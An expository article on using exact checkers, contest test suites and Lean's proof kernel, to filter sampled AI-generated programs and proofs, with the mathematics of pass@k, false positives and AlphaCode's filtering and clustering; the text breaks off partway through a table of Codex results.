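# Exact checkers as filters for AI-generated code and proofs

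## What an exact checker is and how it selects

An exact checker is a program that returns a fixed pass or fail verdict on a piece of code or a mathematical proof. It runs the code on tests or checks the steps of the proof, without using any learned judgement. Researchers use exact checkers to filter the output of AI models. They draw many attempts at one problem from a model, called candidates or samples, and keep those that pass the checker. The checker compares each candidate with a specification, which is a suite of tests for code and a formally written theorem for a proof. A model can then be useful even if nearly all its candidates are wrong, as long as a few are right and the specification is good enough to separate them from the rest. Two DeepMind systems that work this way are AlphaCode, which writes programs for programming contests, and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in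 the proof assistant Lean.

A small contest problem illustrates the procedure. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses one called Backspace, from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly programming contests. The input is a pair of strings, s and t. Somebody types s from left to right but may press Backspace in place of any letter, and each press deletes the last remaining letter, if there is one. The program must print YES if this can produce t and NO if it can't. Typing "ababa" can produce "ba" if Backspace replaces the first and fourth letters, but it can't produce "bb". The problem statement includes one example test, which contains four such pairs and their answers.

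Suppose a model writes four programs for Backspace. The first prints YES whenever the letters of t occur in s in the right order. It prints YES for "ababa" and "bb", but the example test expects NO, so the filter rejects it. The second prints YES whenever s ends in t. This rule is also wrong, because typing "ab" and then pressing Backspace in place of the "c" turns "abc" into "a", yet "abc" does not end in "a". The program still passes because the rule gives the right answer for all four example pairs. The third tries every possible set of Backspace presses. It is correct, and it passes because the example strings have at most six letters, which leaves at most 64 sets to try. But the problem allows strings of 100,000 letters and gives a program two seconds, so this approach is far too slow. The fourth compares the strings from their ends and, at each mismatch, skips two letters of s, the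 one that Backspace replaced and the one that it deleted. It is correct and fast, and Li and colleagues print a solution of this kind that AlphaCode wrote.

The filter has cut four candidates to three, one of which is worth submitting. Running the example test on a thousand candidates, at two seconds each, would take a single processor a little over half an hour at most.

### How a contest judge works

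The organisers use a larger set of hidden tests, rather than the example test, to decide whether a contestant has solved the problem. Under ICPC ECNA's *Official Rules*, which govern a North American regional round of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the judges compile each submission and run it on data that the team has not seen. They reject it if any output is wrong. On Codeforces, according to the formal rules that MikeMirzayanov posted there, a program passes a test only if it prints the right answer, ends without an error code and stays within the time and memory limits. The limits apply to each test separately, so a slow program can pass the small tests and fail on a large one. Contestants learn whether their submission passed, but not always why it failed.

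Programming contests penalize wrong submissions or limit the total number of submissions. ICPC's *Contest Rules* rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for every rejected run on a problem that the team later solves. A team that solves a problem at minute 60 after two rejections scores 100 minutes. Codeforces takes 50 points off a solution for each earlier submission to the same problem, except those that fail to compile or fail the first test. CEOI 2024, an olympiad in informatics, allowed at most 50 submissions per task. Without a penalty or limit, a contestant could submit every candidate program and use the hidden tests to find one that passes.

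Codeforces also splits its hidden tests. During a round it runs only "pretests", usually two to ten, and warns contestants that these do not check a solution completely. The main set runs after the round ends. Before then, a contestant who has locked in a solution may read the code of others in the same virtual room and propose an input on which it will fail. A successful "hack" earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. By allowing hacks, Codeforces acknowledges that a wrong program can pass the pretests and go undetected until somebody thinks of the right input.

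### Lean, tactics and the kernel

For mathematics the checker is of a different kind. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, that is, a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Lean's reference manual gives its aim as a small trusted core combined with strong automation. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from an example in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook:

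```
theorem sandwich (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro h1
  exact And.intro h2 h1
```

The formal statement is the part of the top line before the sign `:=`. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and two hypotheses, `h1`, which is a proof of p, and `h2`, which is a proof of q. The claim, "p and q and p", follows the last colon before `:=` (the sign ∧ means "and"). The theorem is trivial, which makes it easy to see what the machinery does.

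The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that advance the proof by a step. Lean keeps a proof state, which consists of the goals still open and the hypotheses available for each. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". Applying it with `h1` proves the left-hand p and leaves one goal, "q and p". The next line proves that goal, so none remain. If a tactic cannot make progress, it fails and Lean reports an error.

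Tactics are a convenience for whoever writes the proof. What they produce behind the scenes is a proof term, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, describe as a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. For the theorem above Lean prints this term:

```
fun p q h1 h2 => ⟨h1, h2, h1⟩
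```

The term is a function that takes any two propositions and a proof of each, and returns three proofs in a row. The kernel, the small core of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs, has checked that they match the claim part by part: `h1` proves p, `h2` proves q, and `h1` proves p again. If the first proof had been `h2`, the kernel would have rejected the term, because `h2` proves q, not p.

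Lean's kernel checks a proof term the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a buggy tactic, or a language model that produces nonsense most of the time. Lean's *Tactic Proofs* points out that a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, since every term still has to pass the kernel. This property makes Lean suitable for filtering. Users have to trust only the kernel, which is a small program, and programmers have independently reimplemented it. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* lists versions in Rust and in Lean itself alongside the C++ original, so the implementations can be checked against one another.

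Lean lets a person state a theorem and prove it later by writing `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean issues a warning but continues, because `sorry` uses a special axiom that can prove anything. A candidate that contains `sorry` is an unfinished proof, and the harness (the software around the checker that runs candidates and records verdicts) has to treat it as a failure. Searching the text for `sorry` is not enough, because the proof may depend on an earlier lemma that contains it. Lean's manual recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list should contain no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones.

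Hardly anyone writes proofs from bare logic. Mathlib, a library written collaboratively by its users, supplies definitions, proved theorems and additional tactics. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, which is built on Mathlib, proves in its introduction that m·n is even whenever n is even. The proof takes a number k with n = 2k, gives m·k as the number whose double is m·n, replaces n with 2k in the goal and leaves the remaining algebra to a tactic called `ring`. The specification also depends on Mathlib, because the library's definition of "even" determines what a formal statement containing that word means.

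### What a pass establishes

Passing a test suite shows only that a program gives the right output on the inputs tested. For Backspace, a suite can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because there are about 150 trillion pairs of strings of at most five letters, and the problem allows strings of up to 100,000. People who write tests choose inputs that are likely to expose mistakes, such as very long strings or strings of a single repeated letter. A well-chosen suite can make a wrong program unlikely to pass, but it can't guarantee that the program will fail.

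A proof that passes the kernel covers every case of the formal statement at once. The theorem about even numbers holds for all m and n, including numbers that no computer will ever write out, and a single check settles it. (The guarantee assumes that Lean's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly.)

Neither verdict shows that the specification matches what somebody wanted. The program that prints YES whenever s ends in t meets its specification if that specification is the example test. In Lean, the gap is between the formal statement and the informal one it is meant to express. Somebody might want a proof that a product is even *only if* at least one of its factors is even, write down the theorem above about even numbers by mistake, and get a valid proof of the wrong thing. A formal statement that doesn't match the informal problem is called a misformalization, and the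 kernel can't detect one because it never receives the informal problem. Lean's manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all the kernel checks, from the question of what the theorem's statement means.

In a programming contest, a contestant, human or machine, selects a program using the example tests but is then judged on hidden ones, so the filter is weaker than the judge. With Lean, the kernel is both the filter and the judge. A system can run it on every candidate proof before submitting anything, and one accepted proof is enough.

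### Counting errors and successes

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the checker passes, and a false negative is a right candidate that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for Backspace, and 12 of them are right. If 40 programs pass the example test, including 11 of the right ones, there are 29 false positives and one false negative. The rejected program may have printed "Yes" instead of "YES", which the problem statement allows but a harness that compares outputs letter by letter does not. Li and colleagues call programs "slow positives" if they give correct answers and pass the tests but break the problem's time or memory limits. The program that tries every set of presses would be a slow positive if all the tests were small.

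Two measures describe how well a whole system does over a set of problems. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. If a model writes 1,000 candidates for each of 200 problems and at least one is correct on 90 of them, pass@1000 is 45%. The stricter measure, n@k, is the share solved when the system draws k candidates but may submit only n. If its ten submissions include a correct one on 60 of the 200 problems, 10@1000 is 30%. Li and colleagues note that pass@k equals k@k, where the system may submit every candidate, so it is an upper bound on n@k. The 15-point gap in the example comes from problems for which the model wrote a correct candidate but the system did not submit one. In practice, researchers count a problem as solved when a submission passes all the hidden tests, so false positives in those tests inflate both measures.

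Candidates can also be chosen by a learned scorer or by majority vote. A learned scorer is a model trained to estimate how likely a candidate is to be correct. AlphaCode's developers trained their model to make this prediction about programs, but did not use it when sampling. Majority voting takes the answer on which most candidates agree. AlphaCode uses a similar idea after filtering. It groups programs that give the same outputs on extra inputs (clustering) and submits from the largest group first, which may be a sound choice because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in many ways. The great advantage of scorers and votes is that they work on questions for which nobody has written tests or a formal statement. But a scorer makes its own errors, and nobody can fix them by reading a specification, whereas a person who finds a false positive in a test suite can add the missing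 test. Voting fails when correct candidates are rare, which is when heavy sampling is meant to help. If three of 1,000 candidates are right and 200 share the same mistake, the vote returns the mistake, while a checker with a good specification returns the three.

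## The arithmetic of sampling and filtering

Suppose a model has the same chance p of producing a correct candidate every time it attempts a certain problem, and that the attempts are independent. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, so k candidates are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A perfect checker will find the correct one, so this is also the chance of solving the problem. Its average over a set of problems is the coverage, or pass@k. If p is 0.01, ten candidates solve the problem 9.6% of the time, 100 candidates 63% and 300 candidates 95%. (These probabilities, like all others below that come without a source, are illustrations.)

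A system that stops at the first correct candidate draws 1/p candidates on average, which is 100 in this example. However, 37% of runs need more than 100 candidates, and 5% need more than 300. A problem with p = 0.00001 takes 100,000 candidates on average.

Researchers have to estimate coverage from a finite number of samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to draw N candidates, count the correct ones and calculate the probability that k candidates picked at random from the N include at least one correct one. If 2 of 10 candidates are correct, five picked at random include a correct one 78% of the time, whereas the formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) also uses this method.

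### False positives and the ceiling they set

Now suppose that the checker makes mistakes. Let a be its false positive rate, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, and assume for the moment that every correct candidate passes. Out of all candidates, a share p is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and passes. The share of survivors that are correct is therefore

s = p / (p + (1 − p)a)

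Tests that let through one wrong program in a thousand (a = 0.001) can be excellent for an easy problem and nearly useless for a hard one. Suppose there are a million candidates. If p, the fraction of candidates that are correct, is 0.1, there are 100,000 correct programs and 900 false positives, so about 99% of the survivors are correct. If p is 0.00001, there are 10 correct programs and about 1,000 false positives, so only about 1% of the survivors are correct. As a rule of thumb, a has to be well below p. To make 99% of the survivors correct on the hard problem, the tests could let through only about one wrong program in ten million.

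The number of candidates does not appear in the formula for s. Drawing twice as many yields twice as many correct survivors and twice as many false positives, and a survivor picked at random is no more likely to be correct than before. More sampling only raises the chance that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects in one exact formula. If q is the chance that a candidate passes, whether it is correct or not, a system that submits one random survivor succeeds with probability

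s × (1 − (1 − q)^k)

The proof uses the fact that picking a random survivor is equivalent to checking the candidates in random order and submitting the first that passes. That candidate is correct with probability s, however many fail before it. For the hard problem above, the formula gives the following chances of success.

| Candidates | Perfect checker | Tests with a = 0.001, one submission |
|---|---|---|
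| 100 | 0.10% | 0.095% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.99% |

With 100 candidates, the imperfect tests do almost as well as the perfect checker because a false positive has probably not appeared yet. A developer comparing the two at this point would hardly notice a difference. By 10,000 candidates there are about ten false positives, and the success rate with the imperfect tests has levelled off just below 1%. Dorner et al. (2026) prove a related result in *ROC-N-Reroll* for checkers that give scores instead of verdicts. In general, nobody can predict the accuracy of heavy sampling with these checkers from results with light sampling.

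Studies define the false positive rate differently. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term for the share of survivors that are wrong. On the hard problem that share is 99%, while a is 0.1%.

False negatives do less damage. If the checker rejects a share b of the correct candidates, p(1 − b) replaces p in both places where it stands alone in the formula for s:

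s = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With b = 0.2 and p = 0.1, s falls only from 99.1% to 98.9%, and the system needs a quarter more candidates to get a correct one through. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same asymmetry when studying how to divide a budget of attempts among many problems. The gain from concentrating on promising problems remained at a false negative rate of 20% but almost disappeared at a false positive rate of 5%. More sampling doesn't help, though, if the harness rejects every correct candidate for a problem.

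For a Lean proof, a is zero with respect to the formal statement, so every proof that passes the check is correct and the coverage formula applies directly.

### Why solve rates rise with the logarithm of k

On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a whole benchmark often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of k, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds a similar number of percentage points. This happens because a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. The table shows coverage for an imaginary benchmark with five equal-sized groups of problems.

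| Candidates | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |

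From 10 candidates to 10,000, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points, the size of one group. Each increase mostly solves one new group, because the easier groups are already solved and the harder ones still need more candidates. Candidate k + 1 has a p(1 − p)^k chance of being the first success, and Bae notes that this chance is largest when p is 1/(k + 1). The hundredth candidate is therefore most likely to be the first success on problems with p = 0.01, where the chance is 0.37%. On problems with p = 0.0001 the chance is 0.01%, and on problems with p = 0.1 it is smaller still, because an earlier candidate has almost certainly succeeded.

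When a fixed budget must be divided among problems, those of intermediate difficulty should get the most attempts, and hopeless ones few or none. Many published methods instead give the most attempts to the hardest problems. Bae tested such rules on stored samples of mathematics, code and formal proofs. When the model failed on most problems, the best published rule achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over an equal division, even when given the true success rates.

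Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the shape of the curve from the distribution of p. They confirm on 128 mathematics problems that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially with k. They also prove that, for large k, the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to k^(−m) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(m − 1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, m equals 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many candidates reduce it to about a tenth. If very small values of p are more common and m is 0.3, ten times as many candidates only roughly halve it. Over a limited range, a curve with a small m looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so the straight line and the power law can describe the same data.

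*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived such curves both from a mix of easy and difficult problems and from correlations between attempts, so the curve alone does not show which is the cause. The measurements on single problems favour the mix. Schaeffer and colleagues also examine an exception that favours it, from experiments in which attackers repeatedly tried to make models answer harmful requests. Against Llama 3 8B, the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard cases slowed the rise.

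Putting the average p into the coverage formula gives a forecast that is far too high. On the imaginary benchmark, where the average is 0.022, the formula predicts 89% coverage with 100 candidates, but the true coverage is 35%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula at the average p is an upper bound on coverage. In a real case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. The formula at that average predicts 96% coverage with ten attempts, but the success rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

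*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a better forecast by fitting a distribution to the success rates and averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. But the distribution is hardest to measure near p = 0, where it matters most. If a model fails a problem 1,000 times, p may be 0.0001 or zero, and problems with p = 0 limit coverage no matter how many samples are drawn.

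### Limited submissions

A contest system may be allowed several submissions. If a share s of the survivors is correct and the system submits n of them at random, the chance that at least one is correct is about

1 − (1 − s)^n

This is the coverage formula with survivors in place of candidates. It is approximate because the system draws without replacement from a finite pool. If 1% of the survivors are correct, ten submissions solve the problem about 10% of the time, and the system would need 69 for an even chance. If half are correct, ten submissions almost certainly include a correct one.

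Suppose the example tests for the imaginary benchmark let through one wrong program in a thousand on every problem. The share of survivors that are correct is then 99% in the easiest group and 91%, 50%, 9% and 1% in the successively harder ones. Pass@k approaches 100% as sampling increases, but a system that submits one random survivor per problem never solves more than 50% of the benchmark, however many candidates it samples. Ten submissions per problem raise this ceiling to 74%, and tests that are ten times stricter raise it to 70% with a single submission. A system can also improve its chances by using a better method than random choice to pick among the survivors, which is the purpose of AlphaCode's clustering.

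### When a wrong answer has a cost

A programmer who uses a program with a hidden bug may be worse off than with no program. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and no answer count as 0. If a system draws up to k candidates and uses the first that passes, its expected reward on a single problem is

(1 − (1 − q)^k) × (s − c(1 − s))

The left-hand factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which grows with k. The right-hand factor is the average value of a survivor, which does not depend on k. Every additional candidate therefore helps if that average is positive, but if it is negative, every additional candidate hurts and the system should not attempt the problem at all. The average is zero when s = c/(1 + c), so if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, at least 80% of survivors must be correct to break even.

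Accounting for the computation each attempt uses does not create a best finite k on a single problem either. After a rejection, the next attempt takes the same computation and has the same chance of success as the one before, so if one attempt was worth making, the next one is too.

A finite k can be best when a system uses the same k for easy and hard problems without knowing which are which. Stroebl and colleagues model this case with numbers from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs that pass, 96% are correct on easy problems but only 37% on hard ones.

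If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, accepting a passing candidate raises the expected reward only when the candidate is more than 50% likely to be correct. Sampling therefore gains on the easy problems and loses on the hard ones. With these numbers, the expected reward per problem is 0.449 with one candidate, 0.472 with two and 0.461 with three, and it declines towards 0.432 as k grows. The first candidate passes on 90% of easy problems but only 35% of hard ones. If it fails, there is an 83% chance that the problem is hard, and after two failures the chance is 97%. Later passes therefore come almost entirely from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be wrong than right.

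The best limit depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on the tests. In this example, it is three candidates if the penalty is 0.7 and one if the penalty is 2. If the tests let through a tenth of the wrong programs instead of a quarter, 60% of survivors on the hard problems would be correct. Both kinds of problem would then be above the 50% line, so more sampling would always help. Stroebl and colleagues also found low limits, often below ten, in their experiments on real programs.

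### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat *a* as a single number, as if every wrong program had the same small chance of passing. In practice, wrong programs share errors. If no test contains an empty list, every program whose only fault is crashing on empty lists will pass. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, and found that the example tests' false positive rate was zero on most problems but high on some.

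An average rate can then mislead. Suppose a is 0.1 on one problem in a hundred and zero on the rest, which averages 0.001. With p = 0.00001, all survivors are correct on the 99 problems where a is zero, whereas a uniform a of 0.001 would make only 1% of survivors correct on every problem. Heavy sampling would work on those 99 problems and fail on the other one. Averaging s can instead make sampling look more effective than it is. If s averages 1% because one problem in a hundred has only correct survivors and the others have none, ten submissions per problem solve 1% of the problems, not the roughly 10% that a uniform s of 1% would give.

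The false positive rate also depends on the model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the rate again. A stronger model's programs that pass the tests can still be correct more often, because p also rises.

Separate draws from one model, with the same prompt and settings, are close to independent on a given problem. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions of a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems and found that its success rate on each problem hardly changed from session to session. But the draws were repetitive. For a typical problem, 256 answers had about as much variety as 13 equally common ones. Repetition can help a system that groups programs by their behaviour. If 1,000 false positives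 all come from three mistakes and ten correct programs behave alike, there are only four groups, so submitting one program from each is enough to include a correct one.

Candidates become dependent when a system builds them from one another, for example by revising an earlier program or by branching from a shared beginning. A thousand such candidates may be no more likely to include a correct one than a much smaller number of independent candidates, and the coverage formula then overestimates their coverage. Adding a second model brings in new kinds of attempts, but models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would add 5 points on the mathematics problems if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

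## AlphaCode: filtering a million programs per problem

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, generates up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem, filters them with the example tests and submits at most ten of those that pass. Researchers had already sampled language models repeatedly and kept the programs that passed some tests, but on a much smaller scale.

The candidates come from language models of several sizes, the largest with 41 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained them on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, and then on the 13,328 training problems in CodeContests, which come with both correct and incorrect human solutions. They tuned the system on 117 validation problems and kept 165 newer ones as a test set. All the training data predates both sets, so the models can't have memorized the solutions.

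The developers planned to sample heavily, so they chose a design that generates programs quickly. Their 1B model generates 4.74 programs per second on one of Google's TPU chips. The same model with a standard attention mechanism generates 0.37 per second and solves about as many problems from the same number of samples. Even at the faster rate, a single chip would take about 59 hours to generate a million programs for one problem.

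### From a million samples to ten submissions

AlphaCode varies its prompts so that its million samples don't mostly repeat the same few ideas. Half of the prompts ask for Python and half for C++. Each prompt also begins with a difficulty rating and some tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", that indicate a suitable approach. The models train with the true ratings and tags, but Codeforces publishes these only after a contest. For a new problem, AlphaCode therefore gives each sample a random rating between 800 and 3500 and a random set of popular tags.

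The tags change what the model writes. One validation problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when P is divided by each. A program can search for a pair or use 2 and P − 1, which always work because both leave a remainder of 1. Over 2,048 samples, the tag "number theory" led to 29 correct programs and the tag "brute force" to nine. In a wider comparison with 1,024 samples per problem, the 1B model solved 13.5% of problems when every sample had new random tags, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% when all samples for a problem shared one random set. Varying the random tags therefore helped about as much as using the true ones. The overall gain was small, though. When Li and colleagues added random tags and ratings to an earlier version of the system, its solve rate at a million samples went from 21.9% to 22.4%, a difference within the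 margin of error.

Another source of variety is the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model makes unlikely choices as it writes. A higher temperature gives more varied programs but also more broken ones. The best temperature rises with the number of samples, because a system that draws a million programs can tolerate more failures. But a wide range of temperatures gave similar solve rates, so the developers fixed one value.

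Next, AlphaCode runs the samples on the example tests and discards those that fail. On the validation problems, an average of 0.73% of the 41B model's samples pass, so about 7,300 of a million samples remain. If 73 of these are correct, ten programs drawn at random from them would include a correct one about 10% of the time, compared with 0.07% for ten drawn from the original million. The chance is higher because filtering makes the proportion of correct programs 137 times as large.

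Few problems are close to this average. On nine of the 117 validation problems, none of the million samples passed the example tests, and only a little over a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero. On problems that the 41B model solved, the average pass rate was 1.47%, or about 14,700 samples per problem.

AlphaCode then has to choose ten programs from the thousands that survive filtering. Many differ in their text but do the same thing, so a random choice could waste several submissions on one mistake. The developers therefore trained a separate model to generate new test inputs from a problem description. It doesn't need to supply the right answers, because AlphaCode only compares the programs' outputs with one another. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and groups programs that give the same outputs into clusters. It submits one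 program from the largest cluster, then one from the second largest, and so on up to ten. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it returns to the largest and takes another program from each.

For Backspace, the wrong rule that passed the example test (YES whenever s ends in t) gives NO on the extra input s = "abc", t = "a", while correct programs give YES, so this input separates them. But if the extra inputs are all short, a correct program that is too slow for long strings will share a cluster with the fast ones, and AlphaCode may submit the slow one. Some generated inputs also break the problem's rules, and correct programs can respond to these differently, which splits them among several clusters.

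### Why the largest cluster tends to be right

Li and colleagues found that submitting from the largest cluster to the smallest worked best, perhaps because correct programs agree with one another while wrong ones differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, likewise assume that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. *CoSPlay* (2026), a later method for selecting programs, adds that if the correct behaviour is the model's most common one, the largest cluster is increasingly likely to be correct as the number of independent samples grows.

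If a shared mistake is more common than the correct solution, clustering fails as majority voting does, and more sampling only makes the largest cluster more certain to be wrong. The example tests help by removing many common mistakes before clustering. But they miss some mistakes, like the wrong rule for Backspace, that are natural enough for a model to make often.

Submitting ten programs makes this much less of a problem. Suppose that 300 of the 7,300 survivors are correct and form a single cluster. If one mistake occurs 400 times, the largest cluster is wrong, but AlphaCode submits a correct program second. It fails only if at least ten different mistakes each occur more than 300 times.

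Chen and colleagues reproduced the clustering step on the short Python tasks of HumanEval, with 100 programs per task from each of five models. They removed the example tests, so no programs were filtered out before clustering. With one submission per task, clustering raised the solve rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% for a random program to 55.1%, but lowered that of CodeGen, a weaker model with 16 billion parameters, from 29.7% to 27.3%. With ten submissions, clustering raised CodeGen's solve rate from 50.3% to 64.4%. For this model, a program from the largest cluster was slightly less likely to be correct than a random one, but one of the next nine clusters often contained a correct program.

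The quality of the extra inputs also matters. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested this with recent Gemini models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. They had a model list kinds of input, such as an empty list, and then write several inputs of each kind. For one Gemini model, choosing from the largest cluster solved 97.2% of the tasks with these inputs, up from 86.6% with only the inputs from the task description. Replacing the largest-cluster rule with either of two other voting rules changed the score by at most 1.4 points. If no input tests a boundary case, programs that fail only on that case produce the same outputs as correct ones, so none of the rules can separate them.

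Clustering helps less when most candidates are already correct. Jiang and colleagues compared picking a program from the largest cluster with taking the first program that had valid syntax. Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, the clustered choice scored between 1.9 points lower and 1.8 points higher. The first valid program was correct on more than 90% of tasks in all 18 combinations, whereas AlphaCode worked on problems where correct programs were rare.

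### Solve rates on CodeContests

The table shows the share of problems that AlphaCode solved with ten submissions, which is the 10@k measure.

| Model and problem set | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, test | 14.3% | 21.5% | 25.8% | not reported |
| 41B, test | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | not reported |
| 41B with clustering, test | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | not reported |
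| 41B, validation | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41B with clustering, validation | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

At best, AlphaCode solved 29.6% of the test problems, or about 49 of 165. The often-quoted 34.2% is for the validation set, where it solved 40 of 117 problems, but the developers also used that set to tune the system.

With clustering, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000 added 9.0 points on the test set, and increasing it to 100,000 added another 4.2. Li and colleagues report that pass@k rises by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase, as expected for a mix of easy and hard problems, while 10@k falls slightly below this trend at large k. False positives would cause such a shortfall because they take up some of the ten submissions.

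The hidden tests in CodeContests give some wrong results. About a quarter of the validation problems have several valid answers, but the harness accepts only the one that most human solutions give, so it rejects some correct programs. The developers' own audit found that the tests also accept many programs that are too slow. This probably explains why the 41B model solved 31.6% of the eight validation problems rated 3200 or higher, but only 15.9% of the 20 rated 1600 to 1900. On the test set, it solved none of the 12 hardest problems.

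In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) looked for slow programs among the AlphaCode solutions DeepMind had published. They took 22 problems for which AlphaCode had a correct solution in both C++ and Python, and built inputs of the largest size each problem allows. At least eight of the C++ programs and five of the Python programs ran for more than five seconds. The most similar human C++ programs all finished within 1.5 seconds. Some of AlphaCode's slow programs were for problems with the lowest difficulty rating, 800.

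### What the filter and the models each contributed

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing programs from their 1B model's samples. When they chose ten at random without filtering, the solve rate did not rise with the number of samples. It did rise when they filtered on the example tests before choosing at random, and it rose further when they clustered the programs after filtering. Perfect selection, which is the same as pass@k, still had a far higher solve rate than the other three methods.

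The line would have been flat for any model, because ten programs picked at random from a million independent samples are no better than the first ten. Extra samples help only if there is some way to choose among them. The experiment does show that a couple of example tests are enough to make heavy sampling worthwhile. The true gap between this filtering and perfect selection may be smaller than the measured one, because the hidden tests accept some wrong or slow programs, and one is most likely to get through when every sample is submitted.

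At a million samples, the 1B model solved 24.2% of the validation problems with the filter alone and 28.4% with the filter and clustering, a gain well outside the margin of error. At 1,000 samples, clustering made no measurable difference (12.4% without it and 12.2% with it). This is expected because an average of 0.59% of the 1B model's samples pass the filter, so a thousand samples leave about six programs, and AlphaCode can usually submit all of them.

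Other experiments on the validation set allow a rough comparison of the effects of selection and model quality. All the solve rates below are for ten submissions after filtering. They use 100,000 samples and no clustering unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pre-training on GitHub code, 1B model | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| Adding five changes to training and prompts, 1B model | 15.2% | 21.5% |
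| Replacing the 1B model with the 41B model | 21.5% | 28.2% |
| Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000, 1B model | 12.4% | 21.5% |
| Adding clustering, 1B model | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Adding clustering, 41B model | 28.2% | 31.8% |

The gains can't be added together because several rows describe different ways of reaching the same 21.5%. Clustering gives the smallest gains in the table, and better models give large ones. The 41B model without clustering solved 28.2% of the problems from 100,000 samples, about as many as the 1B model with clustering solved from a million.

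The filter has no row of its own because its value depends on the number of samples. With ten samples it is useless, since AlphaCode could submit all ten. With a million, nearly all the benefit of drawing more than ten depends on the filter. The model's quality also matters, because it determines how many of the million are correct.

Training can also change how many false positives pass the filter. AlphaCode's models were trained on human solutions labeled correct or incorrect, and their prompts always label the solution to be written as correct. When the developers changed that label to "incorrect", 10@k fell but pass@k did not. They infer that the model wrote more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones.

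Results for Codex, an earlier code-writing model from OpenAI, show the effect of the filter more directly. The table shows how many problems Codex solved from APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. It compares five submissions made without a filter to five made after using the example tests to filter 1,000 samples. The bottom row shows the result of submitting all 1,000.

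| Codex on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
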